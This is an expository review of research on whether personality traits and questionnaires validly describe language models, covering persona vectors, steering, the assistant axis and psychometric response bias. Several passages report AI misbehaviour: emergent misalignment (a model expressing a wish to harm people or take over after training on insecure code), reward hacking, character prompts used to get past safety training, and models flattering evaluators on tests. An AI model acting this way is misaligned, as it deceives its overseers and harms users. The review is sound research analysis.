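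Zierahn and colleagues want researchers to spend less effort on traits and more on particular tasks. A researcher would ask how different styles of response affect the people who work with a model, rather than whether the model is agreeable. A school choosing between tutoring programs could use this kind of evidence whether or not the programs have personalities. It could count how often each program corrects a wrong answer and how often it gives away the solution, then compare how much pupils learn.

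Many of Zhao and colleagues' features are descriptions of this kind, such as the share of an agent's actions that consist of planning. But trait words easily return in the names of their six dimensions. A model scores high on "responsible" by using words like "we", "you", "please" and "thanks". High scorers were less successful at their tasks, with a correlation of −0.31, which would be strange if the dimension measured responsibility. The result makes more sense if the dimension measures a conversational style that was common in older, less capable models, and newer models did score much lower on it.

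Task descriptions may not carry over to other tasks. A company can't tell from a count of corrected algebra mistakes whether the same model will contradict a customer. People use trait words because one word covers many situations. In the agent records, 179 features were stable within tasks. A broader term may be justified for the 118 that also generalized across tasks, but a task description is safer for the other 61.

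Zierahn and colleagues therefore also propose searching for model-specific constructs, such as how strictly a model follows instructions and how well it adapts. They would hold these constructs to the same six criteria, and check that any test of them gives stable scores when repeated, is consistent across situations and shows measurement invariance.

### Dimensions from users' descriptions

The search for new dimensions began before ChatGPT. In *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach* (2020), Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues applied the lexical method behind the Big Five to voice assistants. They suspected that a list of adjectives for describing people would leave out words people use for machines, such as "robotic".

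The researchers collected adjectives in three ways. In an online survey, 135 people each gave five adjectives for an assistant. In a laboratory, 30 people described Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant after using them. The researchers also searched 30,000 app reviews. Only 28 adjectives appeared in all three sources, so a single method would have missed much of the vocabulary. They then added 339 adjectives from research on human personality and removed synonyms and unsuitable words, leaving 349.

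In the main study, 744 people rated one of the three assistants on every adjective. Factor analysis produced ten dimensions:

- confrontational
- dysfunctional
- serviceable
- unstable
- approachable
- social-entertaining
- social-inclined
- social-assisting
- self-conscious
- artificial

These dimensions do not match the Big Five. Words for agreeableness fell into several of them, and some dimensions mixed social and technical faults. The "Dysfunctional" dimension, for instance, included both "moody" and "inoperable".

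Völkel and colleagues called the list a starting point, and their results support that description. The ten dimensions accounted for 49% of the variation in the ratings, and 86 adjectives did not clearly belong to any of them. Most of the dimensions simply describe something good or bad, and ratings on the "confrontational" and "unstable" dimensions correlated at 0.64.

Another problem is that the 744 participants rated only three assistants. In studies of human traits, participants rate many different people, so the factors can reflect differences between those people. Here, most of the variation probably came from differences in the participants' opinions and experiences, so the ten dimensions may reflect how users disagree more than how voice assistants differ.

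Kovačević, Holz and Groß, with Rafael Wampfler, later looked for a language model's personality dimensions in *The Personality Dimensions GPT-3 Expresses During Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2024). In the final stage, 425 people rated 147 descriptors, which yielded eight dimensions named decency, profoundness, instability, vibrancy, engagement, neuroticism, serviceability and subservience. The team concluded that human personality models overlap with people's impressions of the chatbot but do not fully transfer. The impressions also differed from those of voice assistants, whose users paid more attention to service and function.

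Both lists are now mainly of historical interest, because today's models hold much better conversations than GPT-3 or the voice assistants of 2020. Dimensions based on users' descriptions of one technology can become outdated when it changes. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still used the eight GPT-3 dimensions in *From Fixed to Flexible*, turning them into sliders for a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Sixty people adjusted the sliders while talking about stress, a nightmare and team leadership. They wanted engagement, serviceability and decency in all three conversations, but their other preferences depended on the subject.

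The sliders were useful for studying what people want from a chatbot, but using them to describe GPT-4.1 assumes that dimensions found for GPT-3 also suit a newer model. Critics of the Big Five object to the same kind of assumption when researchers apply a test made for people to models.

### Personality as the user's impression

If the dimensions come from users, perhaps the personality does too. Heppner (2024) describes personality as a concept people use to organize information about social partners and predict their behavior, and suggests it probably works similarly with chatbots. On this view, a chatbot's warmth is part of the impression it makes on users. Researchers would study it by questioning users, which psychologists already have methods for doing.

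The personality a model seems to have can depend on the role it plays as well as the traits in its prompt. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer. With no trait in the prompt, it came across as more conscientious as a salesperson or customer and more open as a chat partner. When the study compared roles with trait instructions, the role accounted for about 42% of the variation in openness ratings and the instruction for 25%. For neuroticism ratings, the instruction accounted for 93% of the variation.

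Nagao and colleagues treat their scores as estimates of perceived personality, not true personality. However, the ratings came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A second model mostly agreed with Gemini's ratings, though less so on agreeableness, where the correlation was 0.50. The researchers acknowledge that agreement between models does not show how people would perceive the same conversations.

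Treating personality as an impression can explain why users disagree. In Völkel and colleagues' online survey, 9% of participants described an assistant as calm and 7% described one as cold, and a reserved manner could easily prompt both descriptions. But impressions can't serve every purpose that people expect traits to serve. A company that leaves an agent to work overnight needs to know how it will behave unsupervised, and a pleasant conversation beforehand may be a poor guide to that.

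### Matching the evidence to the claim

Lin would allow psychological terms for models if researchers provide the evidence each claim requires. Lin's dual-validity framework combines two sets of standards from psychology. The first comes from psychometrics and concerns what a score means. Lin asks for evidence about the content of the items, the process behind the answers, the structure of the answers, their relationship to other measures and the consequences of using the scores.

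The other set concerns cause and effect. Lin gives the example of a study that compared simulated Chinese respondents, prompted in Chinese, with simulated American respondents, prompted in English. Even with a perfect questionnaire, the researchers could not have told whether culture or language caused a difference. They would have needed to test both identities in both languages.

A well-designed experiment can't compensate for a poor questionnaire either. The correlation between a test and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. If the reliability is 0.40, the highest correlation a researcher could expect to observe is about 0.63, even if the other measure is perfect.

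How much evidence a researcher needs depends on what they want to claim. Lin distinguishes four uses of a model and, in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2026), turns the framework into a six-stage procedure. The table applies the four uses to conscientiousness.

| Use of the model | Example of a claim | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Research tool | The model can rate conscientiousness in people's essays | Agreement with human raters or another accepted standard |
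| Behavioural characterization | This assistant shows a conscientious pattern of behaviour | Reliable scores, a sensible structure, links to other measures and evidence about how the answers arise |
| Human simulation | These simulated employees respond as real employees do | The evidence for characterization, plus a match with human data that survives changes in wording and task |
| Cognitive modelling | The model helps explain how conscientiousness works in people | The evidence for simulation, plus experiments on the processes inside the network |

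The framework helps separate imitating a trait from having one. To show that a model imitates conscientiousness, a researcher has to compare it with conscientious people. The imitation can be excellent even if nothing in the network resembles the human trait. To show that the assistant has the trait, a researcher needs evidence that a lasting attribute produces its behaviour, not just that its questionnaire answers resemble people's. Serapio-García and colleagues' results with simulated respondents are better evidence of imitating a trait than of having one.

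Lin's ranking doesn't fully fit this distinction. Each use in the table builds on the requirements of the one above it, so using a model to simulate people requires all the evidence needed to characterize the model itself. But an actor can play a miser convincingly without being consistently stingy, and a model might simulate an employee without having a stable pattern of its own. Lin leaves open what standards would justify using a model to reproduce human responses without implying that it has the attribute, and whether researchers can sometimes take the steps out of order.

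Lin's framework requires experiments inside the network only for cognitive modelling, but on Borsboom's definition the attribute must cause any valid test score. To test that directly for conscientiousness, a researcher would have to find a candidate for the trait in the network, strengthen or weaken it, and see whether the questionnaire answers and the behaviour changed together. Psychologists have no comparable way to adjust a single trait in a person, but researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can try to do so in the model.

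## The view that personas are a machine-learning question

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, already strengthen and weaken traits inside neural networks. Many came to the subject through a problem with training rather than through personality psychology. Developers can train a model in only a limited range of situations, and training on one behaviour can change others.

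The best-known example is emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Another model, trained to use outdated names for birds, answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century and said that the United States has 38 states. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain both results by asking what kind of person would write such code or use such names.

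Researchers study such effects by training a model on one behaviour and measuring what else changes, which doesn't require a personality inventory. Newcomers may not encounter personality psychology. For example, *LLMs roleplay characters*, a forum introduction to the "psychology" of language models, recommends three texts: essays by the bloggers nostalgebraist and Janus, and the work on persona selection from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

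### Personas as bundles of tendencies

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* defines personas loosely as "collections of correlated propensities". A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way. If models that flatter users also tend to hide their mistakes, flattery and concealment belong to the same persona. Unlike a trait, a persona in this sense need not last or distinguish one individual from another. The group thinks a model can have several personas and can share a persona with other models.

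The Center studies personas mainly to predict how models will behave in situations their training did not cover. If a bundle of behaviors already exists in the network, rewarding some of them should bring out the rest. In one small experiment the group cites, a researcher gave a model a "persona" that consisted of writing certain passwords. When he later trained the model to produce some of the passwords, it produced the others too. Writing particular passwords is not a human personality trait, so this kind of generalization does not depend on human traits.

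Personas might also help where developers can't train a behaviour directly. For example, models sometimes get a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it, which is called reward hacking. Tasks without flaws are hard to build, but developers might be able to encourage a persona that doesn't cheat. The Center is particularly concerned about malicious traits such as sadism, because a powerful system with one could cause suffering on a large scale.

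The group states three limitations:

- **Optimization may determine the propensities.** A perfectly rational agent's behaviour would follow from its goals, its beliefs and its way of making decisions, so a persona would have nothing left to explain. Heavy training might also always produce certain propensities because they help with almost any goal.
- **Personas may become alien.** Very advanced systems could have personas that human intuition doesn't fit.
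- **The frame may be invalid.** "Persona" may be an imprecise concept that doesn't match any real division in how models behave.

The Center calls the last limitation minor and says its main claims do not depend heavily on it. The limitation is about whether the tendencies form real bundles, which psychologists call a question of construct validity. But if they don't, training one won't reliably bring out the others, and the research loses its main reason.

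### Treating the assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model is a theory of where the bundles come from. In pre-training, a network learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional heroes and robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant persona.

In the forum version of the text, *The persona selection model*, they describe training as a way of updating on evidence. Each training example makes the characters who would have given that answer more probable, and the rest less so. For two possible characters, the rule is:

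new odds = old odds × (probability of the example from character A / probability of the example from character B)

Suppose a network initially treats a careless programmer as 100 times more probable than a malicious one, but a malicious programmer is twice as likely to write each insecure example. Ten examples multiply the odds of malice by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, making the malicious programmer about ten times more probable than the careless one. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that training works exactly like this, but the arithmetic shows how small pieces of evidence could add up to a change of character.

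Their best evidence comes from a variation on the insecure-code experiment. When researchers kept the same code but changed the user's request to ask explicitly for insecure code, the model did not become broadly misaligned. The code alone therefore can't explain the original result. Changing the request in this way is called inoculation prompting, and Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play rather than for bullying.

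Some researchers consider it risky to attribute beliefs or goals to a network, but sensible to attribute them to the assistant persona, as readers do with characters in a novel. To write the assistant's lines, the network needs some representation of what the assistant is like. A developer can therefore predict the assistant's behaviour by reasoning as if it had a human-like psychology, whether or not it feels anything.

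For example, a developer who wants a model to keep its system prompt secret could train it to reply "I don't know" or "I can't say". Both answers protect the secret, but the first is a lie, and Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would make the assistant more willing to lie in general. They base this prediction on everyday knowledge of people, without a theory of personality or a test.

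Under the theory, the assistant need not be a single character who stays the same in every context, so it may lack the consistency that Zierahn and colleagues require of a trait. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the assistant persona explains. In one test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a *user's* message about a coin toss. Heads meant that the model would get a probability problem, and tails meant that it would have to plan the poisoning of a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the base model typically gave both outcomes about equal probability. The assistant's preferences had affected the user's message, either because the assistant's traits carry over to other characters or because the network has preferences of its own.

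### How to compute a persona vector

Alignment researchers can look for a persona inside the network as well as in its answers. As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use persona vectors as a personality test. For extraversion, the procedure is as follows:

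1. The researchers prepare three prompts: one that asks for outgoing behaviour, one that asks for reserved behaviour and a neutral one.
2. The model answers the same questions under each prompt. The researchers record the activations at one layer and average them, which gives *h*(out), *h*(res) and *h*(neu).
3. They subtract to get the persona vector: *v* = *h*(out) − *h*(res).
4. They calculate how far along this vector the neutral answers lie: *c* = (*h*(neu) − *h*(res)) · *v* / (*v* · *v*). The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results.
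5. Another language model acts as a judge and rates the outgoing and reserved answers for extraversion from 0 to 100. The final score is the reserved rating plus *c* times the difference between the two ratings.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the average activations are (5, 3) for outgoing answers, (1, 1) for reserved ones and (4, 1) for neutral ones. The persona vector is (5, 3) − (1, 1) = (4, 2), and the neutral answers differ from the reserved ones by (3, 0). So *c* = (3 × 4 + 0 × 2) / (4 × 4 + 2 × 2) = 12 / 20 = 0.6. If the judge rates the outgoing answers 90 and the reserved ones 20, the model's extraversion score is 20 + 0.6 × (90 − 20) = 62.

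Researchers can use the same vector to monitor a trait by measuring how far the activations move along it during a conversation. They can also change the trait by adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering. Marks and colleagues describe 2025 work in which researchers found vectors for "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Steering with a vector produced the matching behaviour, and both prompts and training data could shift a model along it. A developer could therefore check whether new training data is making a model more sycophantic.

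### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to whole characters. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five prompts per role. A judge model removed the answers in which the model being tested had not taken on the role. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

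In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles like reviewer and analyst, with the default assistant close to the reviewer and analyst. To measure this more directly, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the assistant's average and called the result the assistant axis.

They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. A position on the axis is therefore closer to what psychologists call a state than to a trait.

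The further a model's first answer drifted from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model went on to answer a harmful question, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the axis doesn't measure how good a role is. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

To limit drift, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis, *τ*, and corrected the activations whenever they fell below it:

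*h*(new) = *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

If the minimum is 10 and the activations are at 7, the formula raises them by 3. If they are at 12, it doesn't change them. When prompts used a character to get around safety training, this reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in two models, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The team reported the best of the many settings it tried, so the benefit could be smaller on new tests.

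The drift is also relevant to an earlier proposal by the forum writer eggsyntax. *On the functional self of LLMs* asks whether models develop a "persistent cluster of values, preferences, outlooks, behavioral tendencies" and perhaps goals, separate from both the assistant persona and prompted characters. Eggsyntax sees three possibilities: the model has such a self, its self is the assistant persona, or it has only a collection of personas. One suggested test is to measure how much training it takes to remove each trait, since the traits that take the most may be the central ones.

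A functional self would be closer than a persona to what psychologists call personality, because it would persist whatever character the model played. The evidence that models have one is mixed so far. Lu and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the three models they tested had fully internalized the assistant persona, while the coin-toss result suggests that some preferences extend beyond that persona. In a later comment on the Center on Long-Term Risk's post, Eggsyntax said he had become less convinced by the "functional self" framing.

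### Whether looking inside avoids the validity problem

A personality test can be more reliable when it uses a model's activations. Ma and colleagues tested models with ten versions of each set of prompts. When they changed the wording of the questions, Qwen-2.5-7B's extraversion scores had standard deviations of 10.5 and 12.8 points on two questionnaires. The standard deviation was 2.5 with the persona vector, which they tested on different sets of questions.

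However, the methods gave different scores for the model's extraversion. The two questionnaires averaged 47.5 and 66.7, a judge's ratings of the model's free answers averaged 58.8, and the persona-vector method gave 42.9. At most one of these figures can be right, but Ma and colleagues claim only stability, not a correct absolute score.

The persona vector also depends on what people mean by "extraverted", because researchers or a language model write the prompts in ordinary words and a judge model that learned from human text rates the answers. The score shows where the default assistant falls between two prompted characters, assuming it lies near the line between them, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge it may not. They also note that changing one trait may change others because the vectors can be correlated, which a psychologist would recognize as a problem of discriminant validity.

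*From Representations to Behaviors* warns that a vector may reflect vocabulary instead of a trait. The paper used a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, and looked for features that responded to one end of a trait. It compared 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situations, before and after rewording them all. The neuroticism feature was active in 274 more high-neuroticism texts than low-neuroticism ones before the rewording, but only 151 more afterward. The gap for conscientiousness hardly changed, from 316 to 329. Wording therefore seems to explain part of the neuroticism result but not the conscientiousness result.

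The judge models are imperfect too. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) showed people 100 of a model's answers and asked which end of a trait each one expressed. Pairs of people agreed only 76% of the time, and the judge model did about as well, agreeing with people 73% of the time.

Looking inside the network gives researchers a better way to investigate the validity problem, though it doesn't avoid it. Steering lets them run the causal test that Borsboom's definition of validity calls for. If a judge finds more extraversion after researchers add the extraversion vector, that mostly confirms that the vector does what they built it to do. A change in behaviour that played no part in building the vector is stronger evidence. *From Representations to Behaviors* reports that steering also changed how a model performed on tests of social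 ability, with gains and losses similar to those in research on human personality.

### A "big 5" for models, and Jung

Alignment researchers borrow from psychology even when they don't start from it. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects techniques inspired by cognitive science and behavioural psychology to work on personas. A follow-up post, *Concrete research ideas on AI personas*, asks which traits change together in further training, and whether researchers could map "the big 5" for language models. The aim is to find a few dimensions that predict a model's behaviour in many contexts, and the post suggests the assistant axis as one candidate.

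A researcher could draw up such a list by training many copies of a network, each on a different behaviour, and then measuring a wide range of other behaviours in every copy. The resulting dimensions would be model-specific constructs of the kind Zierahn and colleagues want. However, they would describe how training changes a model, and might not describe how finished models differ. They would also depend on which behaviours the researcher chose to measure, as the human Big Five depended on the choice of trait words. Finally, copies of a single network might share patterns that other networks lack.

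Two readers of the posts suggested drawing on the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung. One recommended reading him and insisted that this was "a serious suggestion", since the study of human behaviour is not new. Another thought emergent misalignment could be described as a toxic or sociopathic "archetype", Jung's term for a figure that recurs in myths and dreams. Archetypes are a natural comparison for networks that learned from stories, but Jung did not arrive at them by measuring differences between people. Researchers could use archetypes as ideas for characters to look for, and use the work on reliability and validity to help check whether they had found one.

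### Whether human expectations are a good guide

People expect certain traits to go together, such as cruelty and dishonesty. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers these expectations a good starting point for predicting how models will behave. Marks and colleagues go further and expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment.

Geng and colleagues found that at least one network has learned these expectations. They used 77 million ratings of fictional characters from an online quiz to calculate how strongly 385 traits go together in people's impressions. They computed a vector for each trait in Qwen 2.5-7B and measured how similar the vectors were. The two sets of relationships correlated at 0.77, or 0.71 with near-synonyms excluded. The vectors also differed mainly along two dimensions, competence and warmth, which psychologists had found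 in 1968 in people's impressions of one another.

Part of this match may come from the prompts, which named characters from the same quiz. When the researchers used only trait words, the correlation for a subset of 220 traits fell from 0.78 to 0.64, which is still high. But the study compared the network's trait relationships with people's impressions of characters, and did not test whether the network uses those relationships when it acts. Training a model to be rude might leave its honesty unchanged, even if readers expect rude characters to lie.

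One reader on the forum objected that Marks and colleagues could have explained the opposite results just as easily. If the model had stayed harmless, they could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm. One of the three replied that the training examples looked malicious, since the model inserted security holes for no apparent reason. The reader answered that careless programmers write such code every day, but conceded that the bird-name result was harder to dismiss.

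In the persona selection model's terms, they disagreed about how much more likely a malicious programmer is than a careless one to write each example. The reader rightly proposes that researchers state their predictions before training, because an explanation given afterwards is too easy to adjust to fit the results.

Changes in training could also make human expectations less useful. Another commenter on the Center's post argued that extensive training on practical tasks pushes models away from simply imitating people in text. Marks and colleagues accept that more post-training could weaken their theory. They say it did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression, not a measurement. Human expectations are probably a better guide to an assistant in conversation than to an agent trained at length on tasks few people have written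 about.

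## Whether questionnaires measure a trait in a model

Supporters of using human personality tests on language models treat a model's questionnaire score as a measurement of the trait if the test passes psychology's usual checks. Critics suspect that the answers come from something other than the trait. This disagreement matters most for the default assistant, which has no assigned personality to compare with its score. Researchers can test the critics' suspicion with the reverse-keyed items that most inventories already contain.

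### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, start from an equation for a single answer:

answer = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + noise

Here *m* is the midpoint of the answer scale (3 on a five-point scale), and *θ* is the respondent's level of the trait. The keying, *k*, is +1 for an ordinary, or "forward-keyed", item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias, *b*, is positive for a respondent who leans towards the upper end of the scale.

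A trait moves the answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while a bias moves both the same way. If *F* is a respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items and *R* the average answer to the reverse-keyed ones, before anyone flips them, the two parts can be separated:

trait estimate = *m* + (*F* − *R*) / 2

bias estimate = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − *m*

Suppose a model averages 4.0 on the forward-keyed items of a neuroticism scale and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.0 − 3.6) / 2 = 3.2, and its bias is (4.0 + 3.6) / 2 − 3 = 0.8. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would score the model 4.0 and call it anxious, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items would flip the average to 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 and call it fairly calm.

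A balanced inventory, with equal numbers of both kinds of item, would give this model a score of 3.2, because the bias cancels out. But a model whose answers didn't depend on the items would get about the same score. For example, a model that answered 4 to everything would have a trait estimate of exactly 3 and a bias of 1.

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the inventory that Serapio-García and colleagues had used, to 56 instruction-tuned models. Forty-six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. Each model answered every item in a fresh conversation, without an assigned character, and counted as one respondent. The researchers compared the models' answers with an existing set from 20,993 people.

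They then correlated *F* with *R* across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high *F* will have a low *R*, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it will be positive. The table shows the results.

| Trait | 56 models | 51 models, without those that gave one answer throughout | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
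| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

The correlation can be turned into a share:

share of bias = (1 + correlation) / 2

For neuroticism this gives (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84% for the models and (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9% for the people. Across the five traits, response bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Without the five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items, the range for models is still about 78% to 87%.

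These percentages describe differences between respondents, so they don't mean that four fifths of any one model's answer is bias. They would also be high if the models had real but nearly identical traits. If 56 people all weighed 70 kilos, any differences between their readings on a bathroom scale would be error, but the scale might still be accurate. A defender of the inventory could make the same argument about assistants that developers have trained to be equally pleasant.

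The trait estimates count against this defence. Uniformly pleasant models should score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, but Meyer and colleagues report that their models clustered near the midpoint on all five traits. Respondents score near the midpoint when the content of the items has little effect on their answers.

Models also handle negation badly, and many reverse-keyed items contain a "not". The team therefore repeated the analysis using only the reverse-keyed items without a negation, and the correlations hardly changed.

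### High reliability from one-sided questionnaires

Response bias can also make a poor test look reliable. When every item is forward-keyed, a model that tends to choose the upper end of the scale will score high on all of them, and one that tends to choose the lower end will score low. The items then correlate across models, as they would if they all measured the same trait.

To see how much this matters, Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of attitude to risk that 1,507 people had completed for an earlier study. Some were questionnaires, and others were tasks such as choosing between two lotteries. The equivalent of reverse-keying in a task is to make the riskier lottery option A in some problems and option B in others. This distinguishes respondents who like risk, and so switch letters, from those who simply favour the letter B.

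Across all 29 measures, the models appeared less consistent when a larger proportion of the items was reverse-keyed. The correlation between that proportion and the average correlation among a measure's items was −0.95 for the models, against −0.41 for people. On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha for the models was between 0.85 and 0.96, which most psychologists would call good or excellent. On balanced measures, consistency fell to about zero. Alpha was as low as −0.52 on one of the tasks, so using tasks instead of questionnaires doesn't remove the problem.

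A researcher can therefore change a model's profile by choosing different items. Meyer and colleagues scored each model twice on 14 measures, once from the forward-keyed items and once from the reverse-keyed ones. The two profiles were close for the average person and further apart for every model. The gap was larger on risk measures than on personality measures. The team suspects that training data contains more about personality tests, so models may have learned more about how people usually answer them.

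Scores also change with the prompt. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) cites research in which personality scores shifted substantially with the wording of the prompt, the order of the answer options and the type of scale. Meyer and colleagues reversed the order of the options, let models see their earlier answers, and read the answer probabilities instead of having the model write an answer. The link between keying and apparent reliability held in all ten combinations they tried, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. An individual score may therefore depend on the prompt, but an unlucky choice of prompt doesn't explain the problem with one-sided questionnaires.

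### Whether the five traits stay separate

Even a questionnaire free of response bias could fail to measure five traits. In *Personality Without Persons?*, published in July 2026, Zierahn and colleagues assessed the content validity of five Big Five inventories for language models. Items written for people fell short of an adequate standard, but items adapted for models could reach it. They gave the inventory that did best to 244 models from 49 families, a much larger sample than Meyer and colleagues had.

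Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, so a company comparing two assistants by their Big Five profiles would be relying on a very small part of that variation. Four of the five traits also merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. At 0.92, two traits share about 85% of their variation, so a model's score on one of the four largely predicts its scores on the other three.

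Zierahn and colleagues' 3% is the share of the variation in scores that lies between models, whereas Meyer and colleagues' 81% to 90% concerns what the differences between models consist of. Together, the results suggest that models differ little on these inventories, and that much of the difference between them isn't a difference in traits.

The second study is harder to dismiss because it reworded the items that make no sense for a program, and the answers in its sample still did not support the five traits.

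Researchers had found similar problems in smaller studies. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, compared three models with more than a million people on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. Their measure of "agree bias" is exactly twice the bias estimate from Meyer and colleagues' formula. It averaged close to zero in people, and was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's figure was higher than 89% of people's, which is unusual but within the human range.

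Sühr and colleagues then gave the 60-item BFI-2, a newer version of the Big Five Inventory, to the same models while they played 100 briefly described characters, to test whether it was measurement invariant between models and people. In human answers, the items for each trait form a clear group. No model's answers formed five such groups, with or without the characters. Yet some reliability figures were excellent, including an alpha of 0.92 for GPT-4 when it could see its earlier answers.

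The five-factor structure didn't fit the human answers well either. On an index of fit where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is the usual minimum, people's answers scored 0.71 (on the shorter questionnaire), compared with 0.58 for GPT-4's and 0.32 for Llama 2's. The human answers came close to the minimum with a more detailed structure that divided each trait into three parts, and closer still when the structure also allowed for a general tendency to agree. With the models' answers, the calculation for this last structure never reached a solution. A hundred characters is a small sample for a 60-item test, though, so that failure shouldn't carry too much weight, and the missing groups are stronger evidence.

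*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared answers from 365 people in the United Kingdom with about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. It used the 60-item HEXACO personality inventory and a questionnaire about "dark" traits such as sadism. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the largest factor in the HEXACO answers consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less of a trait, even though the items came from different traits. Response bias would be expected to group items this way, by the direction of the question. GPT-4 Turbo gave identical answers to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible.

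Peereboom and colleagues also showed how average scores alone could mislead a researcher. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which might have alarmed anyone planning to use it. But its scores on honesty and humility rose with its scores on the dark traits, with correlations of about 0.41, whereas in people these correlations ran from −0.33 to −0.57. The model's answers therefore probably don't measure either sadism or humility.

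In this study, each model's 400 sets of answers differed mainly because of randomness in its word choice, so they may not contain the differences in traits that factor analysis needs. The researchers acknowledge this problem but reply that even a single respondent's honesty and dark traits should move in opposite directions. That is doubtful, because random changes in one person's answers need not follow the pattern of differences between people. The later studies with 56 and 244 models avoid the problem by treating each model as one respondent.

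Apparent successes also need to be checked against chance. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models as stand-ins for Lithuanian survey respondents. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, the researchers measured how closely the factors in each model's answers matched the human ones, then measured again with the items shuffled. For ten of the models, the match was no better than shuffling could produce, even in cases that passed the usual threshold for an "identical" structure. When most items on a questionnaire measure much the same thing, almost any arrangement of them will look similar.

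### Answers that look good

Balanced keying can't detect some distortions, such as a model always picking the answer that makes it look best. Suppose a model averages 4.5 on forward-keyed agreeableness items, such as "I am kind to people", and 1.5 on reverse-keyed ones, such as "I insult people". Its bias estimate is zero and its trait estimate is 4.5, whether it is kind or only picking the answers that make it look best.

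Psychologists call this second tendency social desirability bias. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) used a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and found the bias in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes research in which models moved towards the more desirable end of each trait, as a job applicant might, once they could infer that someone was evaluating them.

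Post-training appears to encourage such answers. Zierahn and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models had more desirable scores than their base versions. In Peereboom and colleagues' study, all three GPT models scored higher than the human sample on extraversion, agreeableness and openness. Training a model to be kind might produce the same scores as training it to describe itself as kind, and researchers can't distinguish the two using the inventory.

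Meyer and colleagues point out that their analysis would count social desirability, the tendency to choose flattering answers, as trait variation and not as response bias. The 10% to 19% of differences between models that they do not attribute to bias is therefore an upper limit on what the traits could explain, and some of it may come from differences in this tendency.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of another influence on the answers. The researchers gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, empathy, mindfulness, values and other subjects. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for a dimension common to all the questionnaires. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the scores, and they named it after Pinocchio, the puppet who wanted to be a real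 boy.

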